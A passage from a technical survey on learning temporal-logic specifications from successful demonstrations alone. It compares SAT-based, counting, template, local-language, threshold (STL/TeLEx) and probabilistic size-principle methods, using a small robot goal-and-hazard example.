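|---|---|---|---|
| true | F g | yes | adopts F g |
| F g | G ¬h | no | lists nnnn as a failure |
| F g | n U g | yes | adopts n U g |
| n U g | none | – | returns n U g |

Once nnnn is on the list, the learner can no longer return any formula that allows it, including G ¬h, X X n and g U n. If the solver had proposed G ¬h first, the learner would have returned G ¬h instead.

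The printed pseudocode reverses the conditions on the listed run, so that it satisfies φ and violates φ′. Such a run would not eliminate the guess φ′, and the solver could return φ′ again. The correctness proof uses a run that satisfies φ′.

The constraints must also set a limit on how long a distinguishing run can be. Two automata with N states that differ must differ on some run of at most N² steps, and for a formula of size n, N can be as large as 2^(2^n). The safe limit is therefore

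K = 2^(2^(n+1)).

This worst-case length is 256 steps for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 3, about 4.3 billion for n = 4, and a 617-digit number for n = 10. Some formulas differ on much shorter runs. For example, F g and n U g differ on the two-step run hg. But the guarantee requires the learner to allow for the worst case, and no solver can handle constraints of that length.

The solver also needs a variable for each node of the formula at each step of each demonstration, so a ten-node formula and 10,000 demonstrations of ten steps each would take a million variables. To reduce this number, Roy and colleagues adopt a shortcut from Avellaneda and Petrenko. The learner starts with no demonstrations and adds one only when it does not satisfy the current formula, choosing a short one if possible. The final formula is still most specific for the full set, because a formula that is most specific among those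 that fit some of the demonstrations, and that fits them all, is also most specific among those that fit them all.

### What the experiments found

Roy and colleagues first compared their automaton learner with Avellaneda and Petrenko's. They generated 28 random automata with two to ten states and sampled 1,000 accepted runs of one to ten steps from each. Both learners had a limit of 1,000 seconds. On average, the new learner needed 0.14 times as many rounds as the older one but 1.09 times as much time. Roy and colleagues describe the running times as comparable. Each round evidently takes much longer because the solver also has to handle the comparison. They report only speed for this experiment, not how often either learner recovered the original automaton.

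Their second experiment tested formulas, using 12 common LTL patterns such as "a₀ never happens" and "a₀ does not happen before a₁". They generated 10,000 satisfying runs of ten steps for each pattern. The size bound was 10 and the time limit was again 1,000 seconds. The semi-symbolic learner was on average 2.74 times as fast as the version that relies only on invented failures.

The semi-symbolic learner's formula was at least as specific as the true one for five of the 12 patterns, and the other learner's for three. On the remaining seven and nine patterns, respectively, the learners overgeneralized, producing formulas that accept some run the true one forbids. They did so despite having 10,000 successful runs and a procedure designed to prevent overgeneralization. A formula that is too strict also counts as at least as specific, so the semi-symbolic learner may have found the right formula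 fewer than five times.

This could be partly because two of the 12 patterns, as written, have 17 and 19 distinct subformulas, so a bound of 10 excludes them. For the others, a learner may return a most specific formula that is incomparable with the true one, as the robot's learner does when it returns n U g. The theorem rules out a result strictly weaker than a true formula within the bound, but the experiments did not meet its conditions.

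The theorem requires the semi-symbolic learner to consider distinguishing runs up to the doubly exponential limit. In the experiments, Roy and colleagues cut the limit to K = 8, which is shorter than the demonstrations. The solver then cannot distinguish formulas that differ only on runs of more than eight steps. For instance, if the current formula is "true", the learner cannot determine that "the run has at most eight steps" is more specific, because only a run of nine or more steps violates it. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm no longer solves the stated problem with this shortcut, but they consider its formulas good enough in practice.

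A learner that reaches the time limit likewise has, at best, a formula that fits the demonstrations but might not be the most specific. The version that relies only on invented failures needs no limit on the length of runs, so it would still guarantee the most specific formula if it finished. Limiting time or run length tends to leave the learner with a formula that is too weak, an error that further successful demonstrations cannot reveal.

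The third experiment used 10,000 runs of a simulated drone, with labels such as "low battery", "glide" and "change yaw angle". A clustering program had divided the runs into three groups, and each learner had an hour per group. The semi-symbolic learner was on average 261% faster. Roy and colleagues report two of the formulas that the learners found:

- (F glide) → (G glide), meaning that the drone either glides for the whole run or never glides;
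- G(yaw → roll), meaning that whenever the drone changes its yaw angle, it also changes its roll angle.

Both rules are short and easy to read, and both exclude most possible runs. Only two of the 1,024 possible ten-step sequences of gliding and not gliding satisfy the glide rule. The yaw rule holds on about 6% of ten-step runs if every combination of the two labels is equally likely. But the true formula for the drone data is unknown, so nobody can tell whether these rules describe the drone's strategy or only the runs in the sample.

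In a later summary, *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) explain that the runs came from policies trained by reinforcement learning and that the purpose was to explain the strategies behind the three groups. The groups were not separable, so the formulas described the whole data set. Because the learner was given only successes, nothing in the task favored formulas that distinguish one group from another. They also report that the learner took 36 seconds to find the glide rule, which has four distinct subformulas.

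### Counting accepted runs

Bordais and Neider noticed that Roy and colleagues' automaton algorithm could take very many rounds. Each round makes the language smaller, but the best known limit on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. Instead of comparing languages, they propose counting the runs of at most 2n − 2 steps that each automaton accepts and looking for the automaton with the lowest count.

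The length 2n − 2 comes from a known result about automata. If two automata with a and b states accept different languages, they disagree on some run of at most a + b − 2 steps. When each has at most n states, this bound is at most 2n − 2. For ten states this is 18 steps, compared with the 100 steps that Roy and colleagues' constraints allow for.

An automaton with the lowest count is also a most specific one. Suppose A has the lowest count among the consistent automata with at most n states, and another of these automata, A′, is more specific. The two languages differ, so the automata disagree on some run of at most 2n − 2 steps. Since A accepts everything that A′ accepts, A must accept this run and A′ must reject it. A′ then accepts fewer short runs than A, which contradicts A having the lowest count.

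A shorter length would not always work. Suppose there is only one label, n, and the only demonstration is nn. Consider two four-state automata. One cycles through its states and accepts runs of 2, 6, 10 and so on steps, and the other accepts only nn. Each accepts exactly one run of at most five steps, so counting runs up to that length cannot separate them. The cyclic automaton accepts a second run at six steps, which is twice the number of states minus two.

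The converse does not hold. For the robot with two-state automata, 2n − 2 is 2, so the learner counts how many of the 13 runs of at most two steps, including the empty run, an automaton accepts.

| Runs the automaton accepts | Accepted runs of at most two steps | Most specific? |
|---|---|---|
| all runs | 13 | no |
| runs that never enter a hazard | 7 | yes |
| runs that reach the goal | 6 | no |
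| runs with a step at the goal since the last hazard | 5 | no |
| runs with an odd number of steps at the goal since the last hazard | 4 | yes |

The automaton for "never enter a hazard" is a most specific one, because no other two-state automaton that fits the demonstrations accepts a proper subset of its language. A learner that counts would still choose the odd-number rule over it. Counting thus settles some ties between incomparable answers, but its criterion is unrelated to the teacher's intentions. It doesn't settle every tie, since a rule requiring an odd number of n steps since the last hazard also has a count of 4.

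### The cost of the lowest count

Counting the short runs that an automaton accepts is easy, even when there are a huge number of them. For each state, a program computes how many runs of length 0 end there, then how many of length 1, and so on, each time adding up the counts of the states that lead to it. This works because each run ends in exactly one state of a deterministic automaton.

Finding the automaton with the lowest count is hard. Bordais and Neider prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some automaton with at most n states accepts all the demonstrations and at most k runs of at most 2n − 2 steps. A program can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. The proof translates a version of SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into sets of demonstrations. The limit on states forces the automaton to merge some histories,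 the limit on accepted runs prevents it from merging others, and the merges that remain encode a solution to the SAT problem.

Because the problem is in NP, a learner can use a SAT solver to answer each question about k and halve the range of possible values each time, which removes the exponential limit on the number of rounds. With three labels and eight states, there are about 7.2 million runs of at most 14 steps, so about 23 questions are enough.

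The theorem does not show that finding a most specific automaton is equally hard, because having the lowest count is a stronger requirement. Bordais and Neider leave open whether the weaker requirement can be met efficiently. Their results also concern automata, and applying the same argument to formulas through equivalent automata would still require runs of doubly exponential length. For formulas of size 10, the length limit would be a number with 309 digits.

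### Does counting help in practice?

Bordais and Neider tested their approach on the 28 samples that Roy and colleagues had used for automata, with the same 1,000-second limit. They ran each learner ten times per sample, with between one and eight states. Their implementation used an integer programming solver, which minimizes a quantity subject to linear inequalities, instead of the halving method.

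It was much slower than Roy and colleagues' learner at both four and six states. Bordais and Neider suggest that integer programming may suit these constraints less well than SAT, and that the lowest count may be a much harder target. They also found that the older learner took at most about 20 rounds on these samples, far below its theoretical limit. The halving method could need about as many questions for eight states, so a better bound on the number of rounds would help little on data like these.

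Counting was more useful for choosing a starting point. Roy and colleagues' learner starts with the automaton that accepts everything. Bordais and Neider's program looks for a better start by generating random transition tables, keeping the one with the lowest count, and changing one transition at a time for as long as the count falls. It repeats this 50 times and passes the best result to Roy and colleagues' learner, which then runs as usual.

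Bordais and Neider tried this on the ten samples for which the older learner took at least 500 seconds. On five of them, the search became much faster, and on three of those five, the total time was also much lower, including the time needed to find the starting point. On the other five, the search was no faster, and on one it was slower. They chose the program's settings by testing them on one of the three samples with the clearest gains, so the advantage might be smaller on new data.

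A very low starting count generally went with a fast search, but they found no clear pattern at higher counts. They suggest running both versions side by side and using the result of whichever finishes first.

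## When is there a single most specific formula?

A learner with a limit on formula size can return any of several incomparable formulas, because the limit excludes their conjunction. With a limit of three nodes, the robot's demonstrations gnnn, ngnn and nnng have four most specific formulas: G ¬h, X X n, n U g and g U n. The demonstrations also satisfy the conjunction of all four, which is more specific than any of them but has 15 nodes.

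### Candidates closed under conjunction

A set of candidates is closed under conjunction if, for any two candidates φ and ψ, it also contains φ ∧ ψ or an equivalent formula. If the set is also finite, the conjunction of all the consistent candidates is a candidate too. This conjunction is consistent because every demonstration satisfies each of its parts. It implies every other consistent candidate, so it is the single most specific formula, apart from equivalent ways of writing it.

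*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) defines the closure of the demonstrations as the set of traces that all consistent candidates accept. If the intended formula is a candidate, it accepts every trace in the closure, so a learner that can always return the closure never overgeneralizes.

A learner whose candidates lack this property can fail no matter how many demonstrations it sees. Suppose the only candidates are F g and G ¬h. The test runs are a mixture of good and bad runs, and the good ones also serve as demonstrations. In one case the task is F g and the mixture is half gnnn and half nnnn. In another the task is G ¬h and the mixture is half gnnn and half ghnn. The learner sees only gnnn in both, so it cannot distinguish the cases, and whichever formula it returns misclassifies about half the test runs in one of them. If F g ∧ G ¬h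 is also a candidate, returning it classifies every test run correctly in both cases.

In 1987 Natarajan proved that a learner forbidden to accept any bad run needs a class closed under intersection, which for formulas means conjunction. Natarajan conjectured that closure would still be necessary if the learner only had to be approximately right. Ben-David and colleagues disproved the conjecture with an infinite class that contains the sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for every i from 3 upwards. If a learner sees both 1s and 2s and nothing else, the tightest fit is {1, 2}, which is not in the class. The learner can instead choose i at random from a long list and answer {1, 2, i}, which makes any particular mistake unlikely.

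This solution doesn't work for a finite list of formulas. Ben-David and colleagues' general condition requires the learner to be able to choose at random among consistent candidates so that each run outside the closure has an arbitrarily small chance of being accepted. With n candidates, at least one is chosen with probability 1/n or more, so that candidate must accept nothing outside the closure. The condition therefore holds only if the closure itself is a candidate.

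A learner could also return the conjunction even if it exceeds the size bound. The learner would first have to find all the most specific formulas within the bound, and the result might be too long to read.

### A fixed list of templates

The simplest way to get a closed set of candidates is to list some rules and take all their conjunctions. The learner checks each rule against each demonstration, discards the rules that fail and joins the rest with ∧. For the four-step robot, the templates "a occurs" and "a never occurs", filled in with g, h and n, give six rules and 64 conjunctions. The learner needs only 18 checks, six for each demonstration.

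Three rules remain, so the learner returns F g ∧ F n ∧ G ¬h. This formula accepts 14 traces, which are all the runs the intended task allows except gggg. The demonstrations satisfy F n only by coincidence. If the teacher shows gggg, the learner drops F n and returns the intended formula, F g ∧ G ¬h.

If the intended task is a conjunction of listed rules, the learner keeps all of those rules, since every successful demonstration satisfies them. The learned formula can then be wrong only by being too strict, which further successful demonstrations can correct. A single demonstration that violates a coincidental rule is enough to remove it, and the order of the demonstrations doesn't matter.

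Rules that the demonstrations satisfy vacuously are also consistent with them, so a template learner that filters out such rules may not return the most specific candidate.

Adding templates can only make the learned formula stricter or leave it unchanged. If the template "a occurs at most once" is added, the learner also keeps the rule that the robot may be at the goal for at most one step, and the formula accepts only four traces.

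### Allowed neighbours

A learner can also record which labels appear next to each other and allow only those pairs. Formal-language theorists call the resulting languages strictly 2-local. More generally, a strictly k-local language consists of all sequences whose windows of k neighbouring symbols all belong to a fixed set. *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference* (2012) defines these languages with a marker at each end of the sequence, so that the set also determines how a sequence may begin and end.

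For the four-step robot, the learner fills in a table of 15 yes-or-no entries, one for each of the nine possible pairs of labels, three first labels and three last labels. Allowing only what two tables both allow gives another table of the same kind, so the candidates are closed under conjunction. The most specific candidate that fits the demonstrations allows exactly the pairs, first labels and last labels that appear in them.

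The three demonstrations contain the pairs gn, nn and ng. They begin with g or n and end with g or n. The most specific strictly 2-local language therefore includes eight four-step traces:

nnnn, gnnn, ngnn, nngn, nnng, gngn, gnng and ngng.

As a formula, this language is G ¬h ∧ G ¬(g ∧ X g). The learner has generalized, since the formula accepts ngng, in which the robot leaves the goal and comes back, and no demonstration showed this. But the formula also forbids the robot from staying at the goal for two consecutive steps, because gg never occurred in the demonstrations, and it accepts nnnn, in which the robot never reaches the goal.

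More successful demonstrations would not remove nnnn from the learned language. Any strictly 2-local language that includes the demonstration ngnn also includes nnnn, because ngnn begins with n, contains nn and ends with n. A strictly 2-local rule can forbid a pair of adjacent symbols, but it cannot require the robot to reach the goal at some unspecified step. The learner has followed the subset principle correctly and still accepted a failure, because F g is not among its candidates.

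Longer windows make the language stricter. The table shows the most specific strictly k-local language for the same three demonstrations.

| Window length k | Four-step traces accepted | Acceptable runs rejected (of 15) | Accepts nnnn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | yes |
| 3 | 5 | 11 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | no |

If k is fixed in advance, a learner that collects the observed windows of length k identifies any strictly k-local language in the limit from successes alone. When k can vary, the candidates include every finite set of traces and some infinite sets, so by Gold's theorem no learner can identify all of them in the limit from successes alone.

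Linguists use the same method to model how people learn the sound patterns of a language. In *From Formal Language Theory to Statistical Learning*, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025) credit García and Vidal with an efficient inference method from 1990 and cite later work by Jeffrey Heinz on sound patterns. They also give the example of a language that forbids the sequence "ngt" inside words.

Some sound patterns relate sounds that are far apart, as in languages with vowel harmony, where one vowel restricts which others can occur in the same word. Linguists describe these patterns with strictly piecewise languages, which restrict the order of symbols at any distance. A strictly piecewise learner for the robot records which labels come anywhere before which others. The recorded pairs are again gn, nn and ng, but because gg is absent, the robot can now spend at most one step at the goal. Only five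 four-step traces remain, including nnnn.

### Numerical thresholds

Demonstrations by real robots and cars also contain measurements such as speed. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends temporal formulas to such data by comparing measurements with numbers and putting time windows on the operators. For example, F[0,6] (speed ≤ 10) means the speed is 10 or less at some point within the next six seconds.

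In the template G(speed ≤ c), the number c is unknown, and a smaller c gives a more specific formula. Since c must be at least the highest speed in any demonstration, the most specific consistent formula sets c to that speed. A new demonstration can never lower it. There are infinitely many possible values of c, but a smallest consistent one exists because the highest observed speed is itself consistent. With "speed < c" instead, there would be no most specific formula, because c would have to be above the highest observed speed, and a slightly smaller c would always fit too.

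The learned limit is usually below the true one. If each drive's top speed is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and the limit, the highest speed in nine drives averages 90% of the limit.

In *TeLEx*, Jha, Tiwari and colleagues present a program that learns such thresholds from successes alone. They applied it to 221 seconds of driving on a main road near San Francisco, and it learned that the speed stays at or below 22.01 whenever the steering angle exceeds 0.2 in either direction. This limit is almost exactly the highest speed the driver reached in such a turn during that drive. Jha and colleagues suggest making autonomous cars follow rules learned from good driving. This rule would forbid such a turn at a speed of 23 only because the driver never made one.

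### When two thresholds trade off

One threshold has a single tightest value, but two often do not. Jha and colleagues give an example in which a car slows down as it turns, with speeds of 15, 14, 12, 10 and 8 at intervals of two seconds. Suppose the template is F[0,d] (speed ≤ c), with both the deadline d and the level c unknown. The demonstration satisfies

- speed at most 14 within 2 seconds;
- speed at most 12 within 4 seconds;
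- speed at most 10 within 6 seconds;
- speed at most 8 within 8 seconds.

None of these rules implies another. A car that immediately slows to 13 and stays there satisfies only the first, and one that stays at 15 until it drops to 8 in the eighth second satisfies only the last. A rule with a lower speed threshold has to allow more time to reach it.

The conjunction of the four rules is more specific than any of them, but it doesn't fit the template, which allows only one level and one deadline. A template that allowed more clauses would remove the conflict, and the most specific formula would then describe the car's whole slowdown step by step.

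### TeLEx's tightness score

TeLEx chooses among such settings by maximizing a score. Robustness, the usual score for STL formulas, would be a poor choice because it measures how far a signal is from violating the formula, so weaker formulas get higher scores. In the example, the lowest speed in the first eight seconds is 8, so the robustness of F[0,8] (speed ≤ c) is c − 8. A limit of 1,000 therefore scores 992, while a limit of 10 scores 2.

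Bringing robustness as close to zero as possible is not ideal either. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, which causes problems for optimization methods that follow the slope of a function. The solver might also stop just below zero, where the formula is false. Jha and colleagues therefore replace the margin r by which a measurement meets its threshold with

P(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r),

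where β is at least 1. P is negative when the measurement violates the threshold and zero when it meets it exactly. It rises to a peak just inside the threshold and then falls towards zero. A larger β moves the peak closer to the threshold. The table gives the scores for the speed limit when β is 10.

| Limit c | Robustness | P(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | −0.1 | −0.72 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.24 | 0.24 | 2.24 |
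| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 0.001 |

The best limit is about 8.24, slightly looser than the tightest value of 8.

For a conjunction, TeLEx takes the lower of the two scores. For F, it takes the best score in the time window, and for G the worst. It then multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the length of the window, t₂ − t₁:

- for F, by 2/(1 + e^(γ(t₂ − t₁ + 1))), which favours short windows;
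- for G, by 2/(1 + e^(−γ(t₂ − t₁ + 1))), which favours long ones.

The user sets γ, which is zero or more. A larger γ gives tighter time windows at the expense of looser levels.

For the car that slows down, the learner can choose a level that gives the same peak value of P whatever the deadline, so only the factor for F distinguishes the deadlines. If γ is positive, the shortest deadline that the user allows always scores highest, and if γ is zero, all deadlines tie. The car's behaviour does not affect the choice. With several demonstrations, TeLEx maximizes the lowest score among them, so differences between the demonstrations can also affect the result. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the problem has many solutions in which no parameter can be tightened without loosening another, and they would like to let users state which parameters to tighten.

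The smooth score makes the search faster. For templates with 2 to 24 unknown numbers, a method that uses the score's gradient was 30 to 100 times as fast as one that does not. The slower method did not finish within an hour when there were more than 18 unknowns.

### A formula that no demonstration satisfied

In *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026) tested TeLEx with three templates on 20 trajectories of a robot avoiding an obstacle in a corridor. Ten trajectories passed on each side of the obstacle, and each lasted 24 time steps.

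The first formula bounded x, the robot's position in one direction, and TeLEx found that x stays between −0.35 and 3.16. The second also bounded the other coordinate, y, between −1.35 and 1.27, which gave a box. Every trajectory satisfied both formulas, and Grover and colleagues describe the bounds as very tight. But a box that contains paths on both sides of an obstacle also contains the space between them, so a robot could drive into the obstacle without violating the formula.

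The third template had one box for the early part of the run and one for the later part, and TeLEx set the times when the first ended and the second began. The resulting formula required the robot to be in the first box, with x below 1.69, until step 18, and in the second box, with x above 2.16, from step 15. Between steps 15 and 18 the robot would have to be in both boxes, which do not overlap, so none of the 20 trajectories satisfied the formula.

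The template allowed TeLEx to end the first box at step 12 and begin the second at step 20, and Grover and colleagues note that the trajectories could easily have satisfied that formula. Jha and colleagues prove that the score is negative exactly when a trajectory violates the formula, so this alternative would have scored higher than the one TeLEx learned. The numerical search must therefore have stopped without finding the best settings. It chose times that make both windows as long as the template allows, which is consistent with the score's bias towards long windows for G. Testing the learned formula on the demonstrations would have exposed the error.

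### Limiting each rule instead of the whole formula

*Learning Properties in LTL ∩ ACTL from Positive Examples Only* (Ehlers, Gavran and Neider, 2020) obtains a single answer without templates by limiting the length of each rule but not the number of rules. The method covers properties that can be written in both LTL and ACTL, a logic that describes what must hold in every possible future of a system. *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods* (Gavran, 2022) explains the method in detail.

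Each rule is a chain of states that describes a kind of infinite trace to reject. In each state, certain labels let the chain stay and certain labels move it to the next state. The chain rejects a trace if the trace can reach the last state and remain there forever. For the rule G(act → F reset), the chain can stay in its first state, can move to the second when the action occurs, and can remain there only while no reset occurs. It therefore rejects any trace in which an action has no later reset.

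The learner keeps every chain of length at most n that rejects none of the demonstrations. The learned automaton accepts a trace if none of these chains rejects it. Gavran proves that this gives the single most specific language within the limit. The argument is the same as for conjunction, since combining two sets of chains never makes any chain longer. A larger n gives a language that is at least as specific.

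Suppose each demonstration in the four-step robot example continues with n forever. With chains of up to two states, the learner finds F g and G ¬h. It also forbids staying at the goal forever, since no demonstration does so. It still accepts a run with two steps at the goal followed by n forever, but with chains of three states it rejects that run too.

There are too many chains to test one by one. Gavran's upper limit on their number is 512 with three labels and two states, but 2⁸⁰, or more than 10²⁴, with 16 labels and three states. The learner therefore orders chains by strictness and searches for the strictest ones that fit the demonstrations. In tests on specifications for a hardware bus, it recovered the correct property when it had enough examples. When it had only a few, it ruled out few chains and produced large automata that were hard to interpret.

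Some LTL formulas, such as F(g ∧ X g), which requires two consecutive steps at the goal, have no equivalent set of chains. An equivalent set would have to reject a run that alternates between g and n forever, so some chain in it would end in a state where both g and n let it stay. That chain would also reject a run that alternates until it reaches that state and then has two consecutive steps at the goal, even though this run satisfies the formula. The same argument shows that F G g, which requires the robot to end up at the goal permanently, has no equivalent set either. Roy and colleagues point out that the method therefore cannot extend to all of LTL. Gavran replies in effect that the fragment includes the vast majority of specifications in published case studies.

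### Whoever picks the templates decides the generalization

Each method in the following table returns a single most specific formula for gnnn, ngnn and nnng. The answers differ because the candidates do.

| Rules the learner may combine | Four-step traces accepted | Failures accepted | Acceptable runs rejected (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a occurs", "a never occurs" | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, and "a occurs at most once" | 4 | 0 | 11 |
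| Allowed neighbouring pairs | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Allowed ordered pairs at any distance | 5 | 1 | 11 |

The subset principle works the same way in every row, and the differences come from the choices of the person who wrote the list of rules. That person would have to know in advance that reaching the goal matters and the number of visits does not, which is much of what the learner was supposed to find out.

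Extending the list does not solve the problem, however long it gets. Hayashi and Kamigaito prove that for any fixed, finite set of yes-or-no tests, there is a language that a finite automaton can recognize but no combination of those tests can define. With n tests, a learner can distinguish at most 2ⁿ kinds of trace.

Templates remain popular because they make learning faster and more likely to produce useful rules. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* that a developer who hopes to find G(a → F b) may get a ∨ ¬b from a learner that looks for the shortest formula separating good traces from bad. Their program also needs both kinds of trace, but it looks only for formulas in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees about the system. It found a formula for all 60 benchmarks whose true specification had this form, while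 a general learner with the same three-minute limit found one for 33. It found formulas for 38 of 60 benchmarks with other kinds of specification, and none for one family of seven.

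## Can assumptions about the demonstrator decide how far to generalize?

Suppose the four-step robot's teacher wants only F g and picks each demonstration at random from the 65 traces that satisfy it. The chance that three demonstrations all avoid the hazard is then (15/65)³, or about 1.2%. A learner that knows how the teacher picks demonstrations can therefore treat the absence of hazards as evidence for G ¬h, although no demonstration contradicts F g. Children who learn from what they never hear would be reasoning the same way. The learner no longer needs a template that mentions hazards, but it needs a true assumption about the teacher.

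### The size principle

The size principle, which Pearl uses to explain why children prefer the narrower of two grammars, also applies to formulas. The cognitive scientists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths made it part of a theory of human generalization in 2001. If a formula admits N traces and the teacher picks among them at random, m demonstrations have probability 1/Nᵐ. Each of the robot's demonstrations therefore multiplies the odds of the intended task, F g ∧ G ¬h, over F g by 65/15 ≈ 4.3.

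The principle assumes that the teacher started with a task in mind and produced runs that perform it. If instead the robot was moving for some other reason, and the teacher only confirmed afterwards that its runs were acceptable, the runs would be equally probable under every formula that fits them. The learner could then choose among those formulas only by its initial preferences, and if it preferred short formulas, it would return "true".

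### Scoring six formulas

A learner can combine the size principle with a preference for short formulas by assuming, before it sees any data, that each additional node halves a formula's probability. Multiplying that initial probability by the probability of the demonstrations, and taking the negative logarithm to base 2, gives a score in bits:

size + m × log₂ N.

The most probable formula has the lowest score. The table gives the scores after the three demonstrations gnnn, ngnn and nnng.

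| Formula | Bits for the formula (its size) | Bits for the demonstrations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| F g | 2 | 18.1 | 20.1 |
| G ¬h | 3 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| F g ∧ G ¬h (the intended task) | 6 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| n U (g ∧ ¬X F ¬n) (one visit) | 9 | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| memorizing formula | 44 | 4.8 | 48.8 |

Removing the clauses that fix the length of each run reduces the memorizing formula's size to 32 and its score to 36.8, but it still ranks last. A search through all formulas might find one with a lower score than any of the six chosen here.

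Two wrong formulas tie for first place. G ¬h allows a robot never to reach the goal, and the one-visit formula forbids a robot to stay there. The one-visit formula scores well because three random runs of the intended task would all have exactly one step at the goal with probability (4/15)³ ≈ 1.9%. The one-visit formula guarantees this pattern, which saves 5.7 bits, and it needs only three more nodes than the intended task.

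If the teacher shows nggn, the learner rejects the one-visit formula but still prefers G ¬h to the intended task. These two formulas differ on only one four-step trace, nnnn, so each demonstration favours the intended task by only log₂(16/15) ≈ 0.09 bits. The intended task's extra clause adds three nodes, so it overtakes G ¬h only at the 33rd demonstration. With ten-step runs, it would take 2,129 demonstrations. Nearly every long hazard-free trace reaches the goal somewhere, so requiring the goal excludes very few traces and gives a formula little advantage.

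The result also depends on how many bits each node adds to a formula's score. One bit is a convention, and spelling out a formula with the twelve available symbols would take log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits per node. At that rate, "true" has the lowest score after three demonstrations, just ahead of G ¬h, and the intended task overtakes G ¬h only at the 116th demonstration.

### Comparing the demonstrator with undirected behaviour

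Counting traces treats all 81 as equally likely, but a robot wandering around a building produces some sequences of labels more often than others. A better baseline is the probability q that undirected behaviour in the robot's environment satisfies the formula. A demonstration that satisfies the formula counts as log₂(1/q) bits in its favour. Counting traces is the special case in which q = N/81.

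Suppose that 20% of random runs avoid the hazard, that 5% reach the goal, and that the two events are independent. Then q is 20% for G ¬h, 5% for F g and 1% for the intended task. Adding F g to G ¬h gains log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits per demonstration and increases the formula's size by three nodes. At one bit per node, one demonstration is enough to prefer the intended task to G ¬h. After three demonstrations, the bits gained minus the size come to 4.0 for G ¬h, 11.0 for F g and 13.9 for the intended task. Even if each node counted for 3.6 bits, three demonstrations would justify adding F g. The random-run rates show that reaching the goal is unlikely by chance, and the traces alone do not contain this information.

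This improvement requires a model of the environment, because the learner has to know or estimate what a robot would do there if it had no task.

### Violation cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz built a learner that compares how well a formula fits the demonstrator with how well it fits an agent that picks its actions at random. A useful formula should fit the demonstrator much better. They point out that G true holds for any demonstration but also for random behaviour, so it fails this test.

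Their measure of fit is gentler than "satisfied or violated", because a run that breaks a rule once differs from a run that breaks it constantly. The violation cost of a run is the smallest discounted number of steps that one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula:

Viol(τ) = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the deleted steps t,

where γ is a discount factor below 1, so later violations count less. The learner adds up the violation costs of the m demonstrations and subtracts m times the cost expected of the random agent. The lower the result, the better the formula explains the demonstrations.

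The learner also tries to minimize the number of nodes, but Kasenberg and Scheutz do not specify how to weigh the two aims against each other. Their program returns formulas that no other formula beats on both, and the system's designer chooses among them. It searches by genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates a population of formulas and keeps the better ones. They ran it 20 times per experiment, with 100 formulas over 50 generations, and considered only formulas that begin with G.

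In the first experiment, an agent can choose "try", which leads to a good state with probability 0.01, or another action that never does. The agent wants G good, so it always tries, but in three runs of ten steps it reaches the good state only once. When the learner looked only at the states, G false explained the runs almost as well as G good, and in most of the 20 searches G false was the only formula left. When the learner compared the agent's choices with random choices, G good remained in all 20. A random agent tries half the time, so an agent that always tries has twice the random agent's chance of success, and the learner can detect this even when the attempts fail.

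The second experiment used a vacuum robot that must recharge its battery. The program never returned the intended formula, G((X vacuum) U roomClean). G F roomClean is shorter and fits the three demonstrations slightly better by both measures. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the shorter formulas arguably describe the robot better than the intended one, since they lead to the same behaviour in that room, though they might not in a different room. The environment had only 77 states and five actions, yet a run of the version that considers actions took about nine hours.

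### A demonstrator who usually succeeds

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turn the baseline into a probability. They assume that the demonstrator performs the task with some probability p, and otherwise assume as little as possible. By the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the least committal distribution that matches what one knows, a successful run is then p/q times as likely as it would be under random actions. Estimating p as the share of demonstrations that satisfy the formula gives, in bits,

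m × [p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The method discards formulas that the demonstrator satisfies less often than a random agent would. If every demonstration satisfies the formula, then p = 1 and the expression reduces to m × log₂(1/q), the number of bits in the example above.

They prove that, among nested formulas satisfied by the same demonstrations, the most specific one always has the highest likelihood, because enlarging a formula's language can only raise q. The subset principle therefore follows from the model, as it does in Pearl's account of language learning. But they give all candidates the same prior probability, so long formulas are not penalized. If the candidates included a formula that accepts only the demonstrations, the method would choose it.

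Their experiment avoids this by limiting the candidates. A robot on a grid already knows that it must recharge and avoid lava. A person gives five demonstrations to teach it one more rule, that after touching water it must dry off before recharging. Each of the 930 candidate formulas combines the known task with one new rule from a small grammar. The learner picked exactly the intended rule in about 95 seconds. It calculated q for only 172 formulas, because it can skip a formula if a more specific one fits just as many demonstrations.

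The model also tolerates mistakes. Suppose that one of the robot's ten demonstrations enters the hazard by accident. A learner that requires every demonstration to satisfy the formula would have to reject the intended task and might return F g. With the values of q above, all ten demonstrations satisfy F g, which scores 43 bits. Only nine satisfy the intended task, but it scores 55 bits, because doing something difficult nine times out of ten is stronger evidence of purpose than doing something easier every time. The intended task's four extra nodes do not change this ranking.

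### Agents that slip

When actions have uncertain results, the model wrongly treats the demonstrator as knowing in advance which of its moves will fail. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replace it with a model of an agent that chooses each action knowing only what has happened so far. They test both models on a robot that heads for a recharging tile while avoiding lava, but is blown off course and fails. The older model gave the true task a lower probability than "true", and the lowest of the three tasks compared. The new model gave the true task more than three times the likelihood of each alternative, including "true".

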